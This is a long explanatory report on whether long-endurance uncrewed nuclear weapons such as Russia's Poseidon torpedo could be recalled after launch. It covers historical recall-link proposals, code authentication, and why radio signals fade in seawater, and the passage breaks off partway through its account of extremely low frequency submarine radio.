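# Recalling autonomous nuclear delivery vehicles: why recall links fail and what autonomy costs

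## Recall, autonomy and the weapons concerned

Recalling a nuclear weapon means ordering it, after launch, to stop its attack. For most of the nuclear age the idea had little practical use, because the best-known uncrewed weapons, ballistic missiles, arrive within about half an hour. Some weapons now in development take much longer. Russia is testing a nuclear-powered torpedo that would need a day or two to reach New York from Arctic waters, and a cruise missile that, by Russian accounts, stayed in the air for 15 hours in 2025. North Korea has reported underwater drone trials lasting up to three days. None of these weapons carries a crew, so if the government that launched one changes its mind, or finds that it launched in error, only a message can stop the attack. The link that carries the message can fail, and an enemy can jam it or try to send a forged message through it. Building the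 weapon without a link removes these weaknesses, but its owner then cannot recall it.

### What counts as recall

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes launch platforms from delivery vehicles. A launch platform is the reusable submarine, aircraft, silo or truck that launches a nuclear weapon. A delivery vehicle is the missile, torpedo, drone or bomb that carries the warhead on a single trip from the platform to the target. Recall in the strict sense is an order that stops the attack once the delivery vehicle is on its way, whether the vehicle turns back, disarms or destroys itself. Ordering a bomber to turn round before it has released anything is a decision not to launch, although people often call it recall. The recall link is the whole path a recall order travels, from the person who gives it to the device on board that carries it out.

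Nuclear delivery vehicles have long had some autonomy. Once an intercontinental ballistic missile has left its silo, automatic systems hold its course and navigate by motion sensors, sometimes with star sightings. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish supervised autonomy, in which a human watches the machine at work, from full autonomy, in which the machine runs for a time without anyone watching. They mostly have in mind systems that follow fixed if-then rules, not ones that learn. The most important feature for recall is whether the vehicle accepts messages after launch. Here, a fully autonomous vehicle is one that accepts none and completes its mission on its own. A crude torpedo on a preset course fits that definition, while a sophisticated drone that plots its own route around enemy defences may not if it still has a working receiver.

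A government can also launch a vehicle without yet ordering it to attack. Horowitz and colleagues point out that if a vehicle can loiter until it receives authority to strike, its launch does not have to mean that an attack is imminent. Keeping a vehicle waiting differs from recalling it in what happens if communication fails. A loitering vehicle that never receives the strike order does not attack, unless its designers have set a different rule for lost communication, whereas a vehicle already under orders to strike attacks unless a recall gets through.

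Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military analyst, says the Russian torpedo Poseidon can wait at a fixed spot in the ocean and start on a signal. His remarks appear in iFeng's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese version of an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. William Alberque, a former NATO official, has described a more aggressive use, which Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν* (2026) relays from the Telegraph. Early in a crisis, Russia would launch Poseidons, announce that they were in the water, and threaten to strike American submarine bases if the United States intervened. The threat works only if Russia can hold back the attack when the United States stays out, so the torpedo would have to wait for a strike order or accept a recall.

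### Always and never

Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch when the rightful leader gives the order, and they must never launch by accident or without authority. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Horowitz and colleagues follow on this point, judged it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full. A safeguard against accidental or unauthorized launch can also block an authorized one. For example, a weapon that unlocks only with a code cannot be launched if the code does not arrive.

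The same conflict continues after launch. A recall link supports "never" because it gives the owner a chance to call off a mistaken or unauthorized attack. But it weakens "always" because a fault or a forged message could stop an attack the government meant to carry out. Removing the link eliminates that risk, but also the chance to call off a mistaken or unauthorized attack.

How much automation a state accepts in its nuclear forces probably depends on how safe it believes its retaliatory force to be. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state that is confident it can strike back to see little point in risky automation, and a state that fears losing its arsenal to accept more of it. American officers have tended to prefer keeping people aboard. General Robin Rand, then in charge of the US Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that the new B-21 bomber should fly with a crew,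 especially on nuclear missions. A 2013 Air Force report on remotely piloted aircraft doubted that the service would consider them for nuclear strikes even with new safeguards. A Russian Air Force general, by contrast, said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. These statements are old and concern launch platforms, but they suggest that some nuclear powers value having a human aboard more than others do.

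### How long each weapon leaves for second thoughts

A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, gives a figure closer to 40, and a missile from a submarine close to the enemy coast takes much less time. States build these missiles without a recall device, largely because they fear an enemy would learn to trigger it. Even with such a device, leaders would have to discover the error, agree on what to do and send the order within half an hour.

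Cruise missiles are slower. Most fly at about the speed of an airliner and take a little under three hours to travel 2,500 kilometres, which is long enough for a government to learn that it has made a mistake.

Crewed bombers leave even more time. B-2 crews have flown missions as long as 40 hours, according to Horowitz and colleagues, and until the weapon leaves the aircraft the crew can turn back, query a garbled order or report that something looks wrong. That advantage ends at release, because a bomb falls within minutes and an air-launched cruise missile flies on with nobody aboard.

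Uncrewed underwater vehicles make long journeys, as bombers do, but like missiles they carry no crew. They travel for tens of hours, sometimes days, and during that time the attack can be called off only if a signal can reach them through the sea.

### Poseidon in late 2026

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, launched from a submarine. It was formerly called Status-6, and NATO calls it Kanyon. Vladimir Putin presented it in March 2018 as part of Russia's answer to American missile defences, which it avoids by travelling underwater. It is enormous for a torpedo, with published lengths of 20 to 25 metres and a diameter of up to two metres. Lemmer considers a warhead of about two megatons most likely.

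Most accounts put Poseidon's maximum depth at about 1,000 metres. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, reports a range of 10,000 kilometres, though Lemmer thinks a reactor would make the range practically unlimited. Reported speeds vary more. iFeng gives 60 to 70 knots and Lemmer gives 70, or about 130 kilometres per hour. El Cronista gives up to 100 knots (185 kilometres per hour), and Kommersant's *ВМФ России получил носитель для подводного дрона «Посейдон»* gives up to 200 kilometres per hour. Dnes.bg's *Русия започна изпитанията на "Хабаровск"* (2026) notes that no independent source has confirmed the 100-knot figure. Even 70 knots is well above the roughly 50 that Lemmer gives for conventional torpedoes.

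The most important test so far took place on 28 October 2025, by Putin's account. He announced it the next day at a Moscow military hospital and called it a huge success (TRT World, 2025). Nilsen quotes him more fully as saying that a submarine launched the vehicle with its booster engine, the reactor then started, and the vehicle ran on it for "a certain period of time". In that account, he did not claim that the vehicle had crossed an ocean. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed the test, although Dnes.bg mentions observers who noticed six unidentified ships off the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya that day.

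Russia has one submarine in service that can carry Poseidon, the Belgorod, which shipbuilders converted from an unfinished cruise-missile submarine and handed to the navy in July 2022. It has four Poseidon launch tubes, according to The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026); Lemmer had expected six. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed to carry Poseidon, reportedly has six. Construction began in 2014, with delivery planned for 2020, but the yard did not launch it until 1 November 2025. It first put to sea on 17 August 2026, for trials in the White Sea, according to Russian military bloggers; Nilsen found no official word of the voyage. The Khabarovsk should join the Pacific Fleet, and a sister boat, the Orenburg, is under construction. Experts cited by iFeng expect the navy to receive the Khabarovsk within a year or two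 and the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030.

It is still doubtful whether these submarines have a finished weapon to carry. Putin said on 26 July 2026 that Poseidon was in its final stage and that Russia was working towards putting it on combat duty, according to the Russian state media report *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство* (Petrov, 2026). Even by the official account, then, it was not yet on duty. The Insider finds no confirmation that a deployable weapon exists at all, and adds that testing the complete system would risk an environmental disaster. The submarines, the shore facilities and the at least 11 trials that Lemmer reports, citing US intelligence, show that Russia has spent heavily on the programme, but not that the weapon works.

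Published sources do not establish whether Russia could recall a Poseidon. Lemmer lists this as an open question, along with whether Poseidon is a large torpedo or a vehicle that could roam the oceans for months awaiting orders. Horowitz and colleagues discuss only what would follow if it were recallable and if it were not. A January 2026 remark by Valery Polovinkin, scientific head of the Krylov research centre, does not settle the question. In TASS's *Глава КГНЦ назвал "Посейдон" вершиной развития подводных беспилотников*, he praises the vehicle's ability to steer and to evade, but the Russian verb (*upravlyatsya*) fits control by an onboard computer as well as control from Moscow. Boltenkov's picture of a vehicle that starts on a signal implies a receiver of some kind, but a receiver that works while the vehicle sits still in a known place may be no use at 70 knots and great depth.

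### Burevestnik and Haeil

Burevestnik, which NATO calls Skyfall, is a cruise missile with a small nuclear power unit. Observador's *Putin apresenta míssil de cruzeiro nuclear "único no mundo"* (2025) dates its key test flight to 21 October 2025. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, told Putin that the missile had covered 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours and that this was not its limit. Those figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres per hour, so the missile is no faster than an ordinary cruise missile but can fly for much longer.

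American intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 tests of Burevestnik by 2019, only two of them partly successful, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile* (2026). An explosion at a White Sea test range in August 2019 killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen. Russia never named the weapon involved, but the United States identified it as Burevestnik, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces* reports that Putin said in May 2026 that Burevestnik and Poseidon were in the final stage of work. That August, two aircraft that track missile tests arrived on Novaya Zemlya, and an analyst in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) said this might be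 a sign of another flight.

North Korea's Haeil ("tsunami") is much slower. The state news agency KCNA reported in March 2023 that one had cruised for over 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 metres before setting off a test warhead. In April 2023 it reported that a second version, Haeil-2, had covered 1,000 kilometres in just over 71 hours, or about 14 kilometres per hour (less than 8 knots). South Korea's military thought these claims were exaggerated. If they are roughly right, even a short trip down the Korean coast would take a day or more, during which North Korea might want to stop the attack.

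### Transit times

The number of hours available for recalling a Poseidon is the length of its route in nautical miles divided by its speed in knots. The routes and distances below come from Horowitz and colleagues, and all three routes end at Lower New York Bay. The 100-knot column uses the highest speed reported in El Cronista. The 25-knot column uses Lemmer's figure for an American attack submarine as a stand-in for a Poseidon moving slowly to stay quiet.

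| Starting point | Distance (nautical miles) | At 70 knots | At 100 knots | At 25 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Island, Barents Sea | 4,000 | 57 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours |
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 | 41 hours | 29 hours | 116 hours |
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 10.7 hours | 7.5 hours | 30 hours |

Horowitz and colleagues give distances in "miles", but their totals of 41 and 57 hours are correct only for nautical miles. If they meant land miles, the times at 70 knots would fall to about 36, 50 and 9 hours. The difference matters little. Even at 100 knots, the trip from the Barents Sea would take a day and a half or more, and a slower speed would add days. Lemmer thinks Poseidon may well travel below its top speed to avoid detection, in which case it could still be under way after the governments concerned had begun trying to end the war.

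### Three designs

What an owner could do with those hours depends on how engineers have built the vehicle, and there are three designs to compare.

A recallable vehicle keeps a receiver working after launch and stops its attack if it receives a valid recall. Its owner can therefore reverse the decision to attack, but the link may fail or give an intruder access.

A fully autonomous vehicle accepts no orders after launch, so there are none to jam. Horowitz and colleagues grant that cutting the links closes some routes to a hacker, though not all, and that the owner can no longer recall the vehicle.

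The third design is a recallable vehicle with an environmental fallback, which lets it act on signs it senses around it when no message reaches it. Horowitz and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote and call it stigmergy, the biologists' term for coordination through traces left in a shared environment, such as ants' scent trails. They add that enemy countermeasures or other inputs from the environment might compromise it, and they name no weapon that works this way. On the public evidence, Poseidon could use any of the three designs.

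## How a launched weapon could be called back

The fullest public plan for recalling nuclear weapons deals mainly with ballistic missiles. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed equipping each missile with a receiver that would destroy it in flight on a coded command. He called the device a destructive action link, after the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from using a weapon without the right code. That lock applies before launch, and Frankel wanted a second control for the minutes afterwards.

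He had accidental and unauthorized launches in mind, but a government that changed its mind would need the same steps. Someone has to learn that the launch was a mistake or is no longer wanted, and someone with authority has to decide to stop it. The order then has to reach the weapon, the receiver has to authenticate it, and the vehicle has to break off its attack. Finally, the other side has to find out that the attack has stopped. The attack continues if any of the earlier steps fails, and if only the last one fails, the other side may retaliate even though the attack was called off.

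### Finding out and deciding

How a government discovers a mistaken launch depends on what caused it. In *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2004), David Mosher of the research organisation RAND distinguished three cases: a rogue commander or terrorist launches without authority, a training accident or malfunction launches a missile, or leaders order a launch because they have false information.

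In the first two cases, headquarters may not know at first that a weapon has been launched. Frankel thought existing technology could solve most of this problem. Sensors or radar at the missile fields would detect a launch, as would early-warning satellites, which pick up the heat of rocket exhaust from a country's own missiles as well as an enemy's. Cruise missiles are harder to detect because they give off little heat. Frankel suggested that each one carry a small transmitter to report its launch by satellite, after a delay to avoid revealing the launch platform's position.

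The US Air Force could not stop a missile after launch, so its standing procedure when one appeared about to launch by itself was to park a truck on the silo lid. Security forces hurried to do this in January 1984, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, when a computer fault made a Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three nuclear warheads, appear to be starting its own launch sequence. The officer in charge later denied that there had been a real risk.

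Leaders who order a launch know about it at once, but they may not know that the launch was a mistake. On 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, and soon afterwards they showed Soviet land-based missiles. Officers called NORAD, the North American air defence command, which had no sign of submarine launches, according to Borning (1987).

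That alarm was false, and nobody launched. But Frank von Hippel's *The Author Responds* (2024) notes that American plans to launch before incoming warheads land give the president less than ten minutes to decide. A false alarm could therefore be discovered after the launch order. Frankel estimated that a recall device would give leaders about 20 more minutes, while the missiles were in flight, to work out what had happened, though that might also make them more willing to launch.

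In Frankel's scheme, only people with the authority to order a launch can order a recall, because only they can say which launches are unauthorized. If they delegate launch authority in wartime, they must delegate recall authority to the same level. Where commanders have no authority to decide on a launch, different people must operate the launch and recall systems. No recall order will be sent if the leaders are dead, out of contact or still arguing when time runs out. Frankel doubted that they could be sure of deciding before the missile's engines burned out, so he planned for the order to reach the missile later, in space.

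### Sending the order

By then the missile would usually be beyond the horizon of any transmitter in its home country, so Frankel proposed relaying the order through satellites. Two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, would cover most flight paths, perhaps with a few more in lower polar orbits.

Frankel assumed that a satellite might have to send 50 different 32-bit codes, repeat each six times, and fit one minute of actual transmission into a ten-minute period. That requires 50 × 32 × 6 ÷ 60, or 160 bits per second. At that rate, an ordinary receiver at room temperature picks up about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts of noise. Frankel wanted the transmitter to be strong enough for a signal 100 times that level, which includes a tenfold allowance for losses. With a 40-centimetre dish on the satellite and a missile antenna that receives equally well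 from all directions, the satellite would need to transmit only about 12 watts.

Most of the cost would come from launching the satellites and modifying the missiles. Communication breakdowns are a bigger worry in war than in peace. Frankel expected communications to be intact during an accidental launch, but he conceded that an unauthorized launch might come after some of them had failed. He proposed storing the codes at several hardened sites and using the channels most likely to survive.

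### Recognising a genuine order

The code is a random number. The control centre and the missile each hold a copy, and the missile's receiver compares each incoming number with its own copy, bit by bit. Frankel preferred this to an encrypted sentence such as "destroy the weapon" because an enemy who intercepts enough encrypted sentences may learn to read them, while intercepting one random number reveals nothing about the next.

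An enemy could still try to guess the code. If there are N possible codes and the receiver allows n attempts, the chance of success is n/N. A 32-bit code has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values, so 100 guesses would have about a 2 in 100 million chance of success. Frankel says only that the chance is much less than one in a million. Even if an enemy made 100 guesses at each of 1,000 missiles, all with different codes, the chance of disabling even one would be about 2 in 100,000.

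These odds depend on limiting the number of attempts. A computer might run through all 4.3 billion codes in seconds, so the receiver must accept signals only for a short period, and only as many as are needed to rule out a transmission error. But a genuine order that arrives outside that period fails too, and if false messages count as attempts, they could use up the allowance before the real order arrives. The order is short, which would help on a channel that carries only a few bits at a time.

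Frankel also wanted to replace the codes regularly, in case someone had stolen them. The missile would generate a new random code, encrypt it with a secret key that both sides already held, and send it to the control centre. In his example the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. Writing 1 where the digits match and 0 where they differ gives 010011, which the missile sends. The control centre repeats the operation with the same key and recovers 011010. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. It is safe to use over an open line because an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code from the message.

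### Stopping the attack and proving it

Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest and simplest response to a recall, but the target country's radar would still show it approaching. For ballistic missiles, Frankel therefore wanted to destroy the warhead in space, in a way that the country's sensors could confirm.

Cruise missiles could be recalled less violently than ballistic missiles because a computer already steers them. A recall signal could make the computer disarm the weapon and change course for an uninhabited area, such as an ocean or the North Pole. The missile could also climb to make itself easier to detect on radar and switch on a beacon to signal its new course. If necessary, it could crash. Frankel expected these changes to reduce range only slightly and to need considerably less redesign than the equipment for ballistic missiles.

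The owner would also have to tell the target country exactly when and where the missile was flying, so that the country could check that the attack had stopped. Frankel wanted a hotline built into the recall control centre for this purpose. A 1971 agreement already committed the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of such accidents and to try to render the weapon harmless.

For ballistic missiles this may be the weakest step. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2001), a report from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, Thomas Karas warned that the other side might launch its own missiles as soon as it detected the first ones. By the time it received confirmation that the first missiles had destroyed themselves, it could be too late to recall its own. A nuclear attack could therefore happen even if both countries had working recall devices.

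### The fear of disabling one's own force

Strategic Air Command had rejected recall devices for its operational missiles long before Frankel wrote. General Thomas Power, an early head of the command, argued that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon. John Allen and Peter Levin quote him in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024), drawing on Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. Schlosser adds that the command feared the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up all the missiles in midflight.

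The objection is serious because a stolen set of codes could lead to the loss of a large part of the force at once, while a faulty receiver might lead to the loss of one missile. The owner might discover the theft only after launching. An enemy who believed it had the codes might also be less afraid of retaliation.

Strategic Air Command accepted recall for its bombers. In the State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, from 1958, the Air Force's top officer told the other service chiefs that if an alarm might prove false, he would launch bombers but would not want to launch missiles, which "could not be turned back". Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes the bomber procedure, known as Fail Safe. Crews flew to a set point and turned for home unless they received a coded order to continue. They had to check that order with their base, run several tests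 to rule out a decoy and obtain a further confirmation. Commanders could call them back even after that. A missile's receiver, by contrast, can only compare an order with a stored code.

The retired submarine commanders Frankel consulted disliked his device, mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. But they preferred it to a permissive action link because it would still let a commander fire without waiting for a code. Karas adds that a recall network would be expensive and would allow only a few more minutes for a decision.

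### How well Frankel's answer holds up

Frankel's reply is convincing on guessing, and on eavesdropping as long as the keys stay secret. Espionage is harder to answer, and Frankel admitted that no general principle could reduce its probability to zero. He quoted the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

Frankel's proposals could reduce the damage from a spy but not rule it out. A spy at one missile field would find codes for only a small part of the force. Higher headquarters would hold more codes, so he proposed dividing them among several centres. He also suggested splitting each code into pieces, only some of which would be needed to rebuild it. If any two of three pieces were enough, for example, a thief with one piece could not rebuild the code, and the owner could lose one and still order a recall. A thief who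 obtained two pieces would have the whole code.

Frankel's final safeguard was a "disable code", which would permanently switch off a weapon's recall function. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they could send the code after launch, or even before the launch order, so that a stolen recall code would be useless. Frankel suggested that senior commanders keep the disable codes even if they delegated launch authority, so that headquarters could still recall a weapon that a lower command had fired through a misunderstanding.

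The disable code protects an attack that leaders are sure they want, but it cannot help when they may want to reverse their decision. Frankel therefore said that the control centre should not send it after a launch on warning, meaning a launch in response to signs of an incoming attack. The missiles would then fly with their recall function on, and only the secrecy of the codes would stop an enemy from using it to destroy them. Power's objection therefore remains strong for launches based on false information, which are the launches leaders would most need to recall. It is weaker for launches caused by a rogue crew or a malfunction, because leaders could keep the recall function on in peacetime and switch it off before a war they had firmly decided to fight.

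The physicist Richard Garwin supported controls after launch, but he also sketched a design with no radio link to the missile. In *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* (1997), he suggested that a submarine's missile should destroy itself after launch unless the submarine had already received an authorization code from its government. Sending the code would also automatically notify the other side. This design would stop an unauthorized missile without giving an enemy a radio signal to forge during the flight. But a missile fired in a real war would destroy itself if the code had failed to reach the submarine, and nobody could call back an authorized missile after launch.

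### Test missiles and a revival in 2024

Missiles on test flights already carry much of the equipment that Frankel wanted. Karas writes that the United States and Russia generally fit each one with explosives that break it apart on a radio command if it goes off course. Frankel notes that an American safety officer came within seconds of destroying the third Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, during its test. SpaceWar reports that the Air Force aborted a more recent Minuteman III test in mid-flight.

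Test equipment shows that a missile can receive and obey a destruct command, but this does not resolve Power's objection. Officers on a test range know when the missile will fly and have their transmitters ready, and a false command would ruin only one test. In a war, an enemy would have a strong reason to send false commands to the whole force.

In July 2018 the US Air Force gave Boeing a $15.5 million contract to develop a new "flight termination receiver" for intercontinental missiles, with completion expected by July 2021. The receiver was more likely meant for test flights than for missiles armed for war. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) had found no self-destruct mechanisms on operational missiles, and Allen and Levin wrote in 2024 that recalling one was still impossible. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign against nuclear weapons, took the contract to mean that armed missiles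 would gain a self-destruct function, and it worried that crews who believed they could undo a launch would become careless.

Mosher's RAND briefing had also listed destruct-after-launch devices among ten options for reducing nuclear risk, and proposed deploying a system within five to seven years, after consultations with Russia. According to Allen and Levin, the United States never deployed one.

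Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, want the Pentagon to include a recall link in Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman III. The missile would receive signals but never transmit them. They divide its flight into stages. For about five minutes the engines lift it out of the atmosphere, and transmitters on land, at sea or in space could reach it. It then coasts for 20 to 25 minutes, still within reach. When the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, hot ionised gas surrounds it and blocks radio for most of the last minute, leaving perhaps a few seconds before detonation for an order to get through. Depending on the stage, the order could make the rocket destroy itself, send it into outer space or disarm the warhead.

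Allen and Levin point out that navigation satellites such as GPS send data at about 50 bits per second, which is fast enough for an abort order. At that rate, one of Frankel's 32-bit codes would take less than a second to send. Allen and Levin also argue that officials have badly underestimated how well modern cryptography and chip design can keep an enemy out. They would load new codes into each missile just before launch, so that codes stolen earlier would be useless.

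Allen and Levin make a stronger case than Frankel did in 1990 that their scheme would resist forgery by outsiders, because the technology has improved. The scheme offers less protection against insiders. Someone must still hold the matching code after launch, and Allen and Levin accept that the scheme works only if nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics. They point to physical security at Sandia and other laboratories and to better protection of the chip supply chain, but these measures only reduce the risk of sabotage, so a president still could not have the assurance Bundy described.

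### A slow vehicle under the sea

The launch of a torpedo such as Poseidon would be harder to detect, because satellites that look for rocket exhaust would not pick up its release from a submarine. Moscow would have to rely on a report from the submarine, but sending one could reveal the submarine's position, and a crew that had launched without authority might not report at all.

Once Moscow knew, it would have plenty of time, because the run from the Barents Sea to New York takes 57 hours, about 170 times the 20 minutes that Frankel hoped to gain. Leaders could check the evidence, negotiate with the other side and repeat a recall order many times. The vehicle could respond by turning away from its target, much as Frankel's cruise missile would, and it could surface to show that it had stopped. Until it surfaced, the other side might have no way to confirm that.

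The recall order would be much harder to deliver to a torpedo running at depth. Frankel's calculation relies on radio waves ten centimetres long, which pass easily through air and space but fade out just below the surface of the sea. His 12-watt signal could cover most of one side of the Earth from orbit, but it would not reach the torpedo.

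## Why radio fades in seawater

Seawater blocks radio because it conducts electricity. Dissolved salt breaks up into charged ions, mostly sodium and chloride, and the electric field of a passing radio wave pushes them back and forth. The ions collide with water molecules, turning the wave's energy into heat. The same thing happens in damp soil and rock, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Electromagnetic Signal Attenuation (Skin Depth)*. Air has almost no free charges, so a signal can cross an ocean above the water and then fade a few metres below the surface.

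### The skin depth

The rate of fading follows from two of Maxwell's equations, the laws of electric and magnetic fields. The derivation here follows the University of Texas' *Electromagnetic Waves in Conductors*. One law relates the magnetic field to electric current. In seawater that current has two parts: the flow of ions, and a "displacement current" that comes from the changing electric field itself. When the flow of ions is much the larger part, the displacement current drops out. The other law relates the electric field to changes in the magnetic field. For a wave heading straight down, the two laws combine into

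d²E/dz² = iωμσE

Here E is the electric field, z is the depth and i is the square root of −1, which keeps track of the wave's phase. A trial solution proportional to e^(−γz) works if γ² = iωμσ. Since the square root of i is (1 + i)/√2, γ equals (1 + i)/δ, where

δ = √(2/(ωμσ))

The real part of γ makes the wave's amplitude shrink with depth, and the imaginary part makes the wave oscillate. At depth z, the amplitude is e^(−z/δ) times its value just below the surface. The skin depth δ is the distance over which the amplitude falls to about 37 percent of its initial value.

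In the formula, ω is 2π times the frequency f in hertz, σ is the conductivity in siemens per metre, and μ is the magnetic permeability, which for seawater is practically the same as for empty space (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre). With that value for μ, the formula becomes

δ ≈ 503/√(σf) metres

The approximation holds when σ is much greater than ωε, where ε is the water's permittivity, a measure of how strongly it responds to an electric field. At 1 MHz, the current carried by ions in seawater is about 900 times the displacement current. The two become equal near 900 MHz, far above any frequency a navy would use to reach a submerged vehicle.

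Engineers state losses in decibels, where every 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in power. One skin depth costs 20 × log₁₀(e), or about 8.7 decibels. The usual round figure for the conductivity of seawater is 4 siemens per metre, which gives these losses:

| Frequency | Skin depth | Loss at 20 m | Loss at 100 m | Loss at 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 0.25 m | 690 dB | 3,450 dB | 34,500 dB |
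| 20 kHz | 1.8 m | 98 dB | 488 dB | 4,880 dB |
| 82 Hz | 28 m | 6 dB | 31 dB | 313 dB |

Lower frequencies reach deeper into seawater, but skin depth varies inversely with the square root of the frequency, so doubling the skin depth means cutting the frequency to a quarter.

The sea surface also reflects most of the signal. For a wave arriving from directly overhead, it reflects about 91 percent of the power at 100 MHz, according to a calculation in the University of Texas course notes. By the same formula, only about 0.15 percent of the power enters the water at 20 kHz and 0.01 percent at 82 Hz. This adds losses of about 28 and 40 decibels, respectively, to the figures in the table at any depth.

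### Poseidon at 1,000 metres

At Poseidon's reported maximum depth of 1,000 metres, seawater weakens even an 82 Hz signal by 313 decibels, a factor of about 2 × 10³¹, which no transmitter could make up for. The American system described below radiated about 8 watts at 76 Hz and reached submarines a few hundred feet down. If 8 watts were just enough at 120 metres, an equally strong signal at 1,000 metres would take about 2.4 × 10²⁷ watts, roughly six times the output of the Sun.

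Lowering the frequency does not solve the problem either. A signal would need a frequency of about 1 Hz to lose no more at 1,000 metres than a 76 Hz signal loses at 120 metres. Its wavelength in air would be 300,000 kilometres, and antennas already work very badly at 76 Hz.

So radio from shore cannot recall a Poseidon running at its maximum depth. It might reach one that ran much shallower or rose occasionally to receive signals. North Korea says its Haeil drone cruised at 80 to 150 metres, where an 82 Hz signal would lose 25 to 47 decibels. That loss is manageable, but North Korea has no publicly known transmitter for such low frequencies.

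### Salt and temperature

Water conducts better when it is saltier, because it holds more ions, and when it is warmer, because the ions move more easily. At normal ocean salinity, the conductivity is about 2.9 siemens per metre (S/m) at 0 °C, according to Engineering ToolBox's *Seawater*. The international measurement bureau BIPM lists nominal values for standard seawater of 4.3 S/m at 15 °C and 5.3 S/m at 25 °C.

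Cold seawater conducts electricity less well than warm seawater, so radio passes through it more easily, which slightly favours Arctic routes. At a conductivity of 2.9 siemens per metre, the skin depth at 82 Hz is about 33 metres and the loss at a depth of 1,000 metres is 266 decibels. At 5.3 siemens per metre, the loss is 360 decibels. Most of the ocean is deep and cold, and *Electrical conductivity of the global ocean* (Tyler, Boyer and colleagues, 2017) gives a mean by volume of 3.31 siemens per metre. At that value the loss is 284 decibels, still far too much for a usable radio link.

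Brackish water makes a bigger difference. A map in *Electrical conductivity of the global ocean* shows conductivity, averaged from surface to seabed, as low as 0.2 siemens per metre. At that conductivity, the 82 Hz skin depth would be over 120 metres. But water that fresh presumably lies near river mouths and in enclosed seas, not on the route from the Barents Sea to New York.

### Very low frequency radio

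Navies mostly reach submerged submarines with very low frequency (VLF) radio, at 3 to 30 kHz. The signals travel thousands of kilometres between the Earth's surface and the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and some of their energy leaks into the sea. The wavelengths are 10 to 100 kilometres, so the transmitters need enormous antennas and a lot of power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)* lists a station at Cutler, Maine, that transmits on 24 kHz with up to 1,000 kilowatts.

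VLF signals reach at most a few tens of metres below the surface, so submarines listen with an antenna that sits much higher in the water than the hull. The Naval Submarine League, an American association of submariners, describes two kinds of antenna. Loop antennas, on a mast or in a towed buoy, pick up the wave's magnetic field and normally work several metres down. Wire antennas, which float or trail behind the submarine, pick up the wave's electric field.

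VLF traffic goes only from shore to submarine, because no submarine can carry a VLF transmitter of useful size. FAS's *Submarine Communications Shore Infrastructure*, a US Navy plan from 1995, describes up to four channels of 50 bits per second each, carrying a sequence of messages that normally lasts two hours. That rate is far too slow for speech but ample for one of Frankel's 32-bit recall codes.

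### Extremely low frequency radio

Extremely low frequency (ELF) radio, here meaning below about 300 Hz, reaches submarines at their normal running depth. The American ELF system grew out of Project Sanguine, which the navy first imagined as more than 100 buried transmitter bunkers with an antenna grid covering over 3,000 square miles.

The decisive test came in December 1972, according to *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications*, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Engineers from the laboratory sailed from Naples towards Connecticut aboard the submarine USS Tinosa, which trailed a wire antenna. While submerged, the submarine received a 20-character message at 0.03 bits per second from a test transmitter in Wisconsin that radiated less than one watt at 76 Hz. The laboratory had also found that better coding and filtering of lightning noise could cut the transmitter power in the earlier Sanguine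 design by a factor of 100.

The system the navy finally built was much smaller than Sanguine. It had two sites, at Clam Lake in Wisconsin and Republic in Michigan, which began transmitting together in October 1989. Clam Lake alone had more than 28 miles of overhead line, according to the US Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site* (2001). The navy chose the area because its bedrock conducts poorly, so current had to flow hundreds of metres down through the rock to get from one end of the antenna to the other. This made the ground part of the antenna. The two sites together radiated only about 8 watts, although Clam Lake's backup generators could supply up to 3 million watts.

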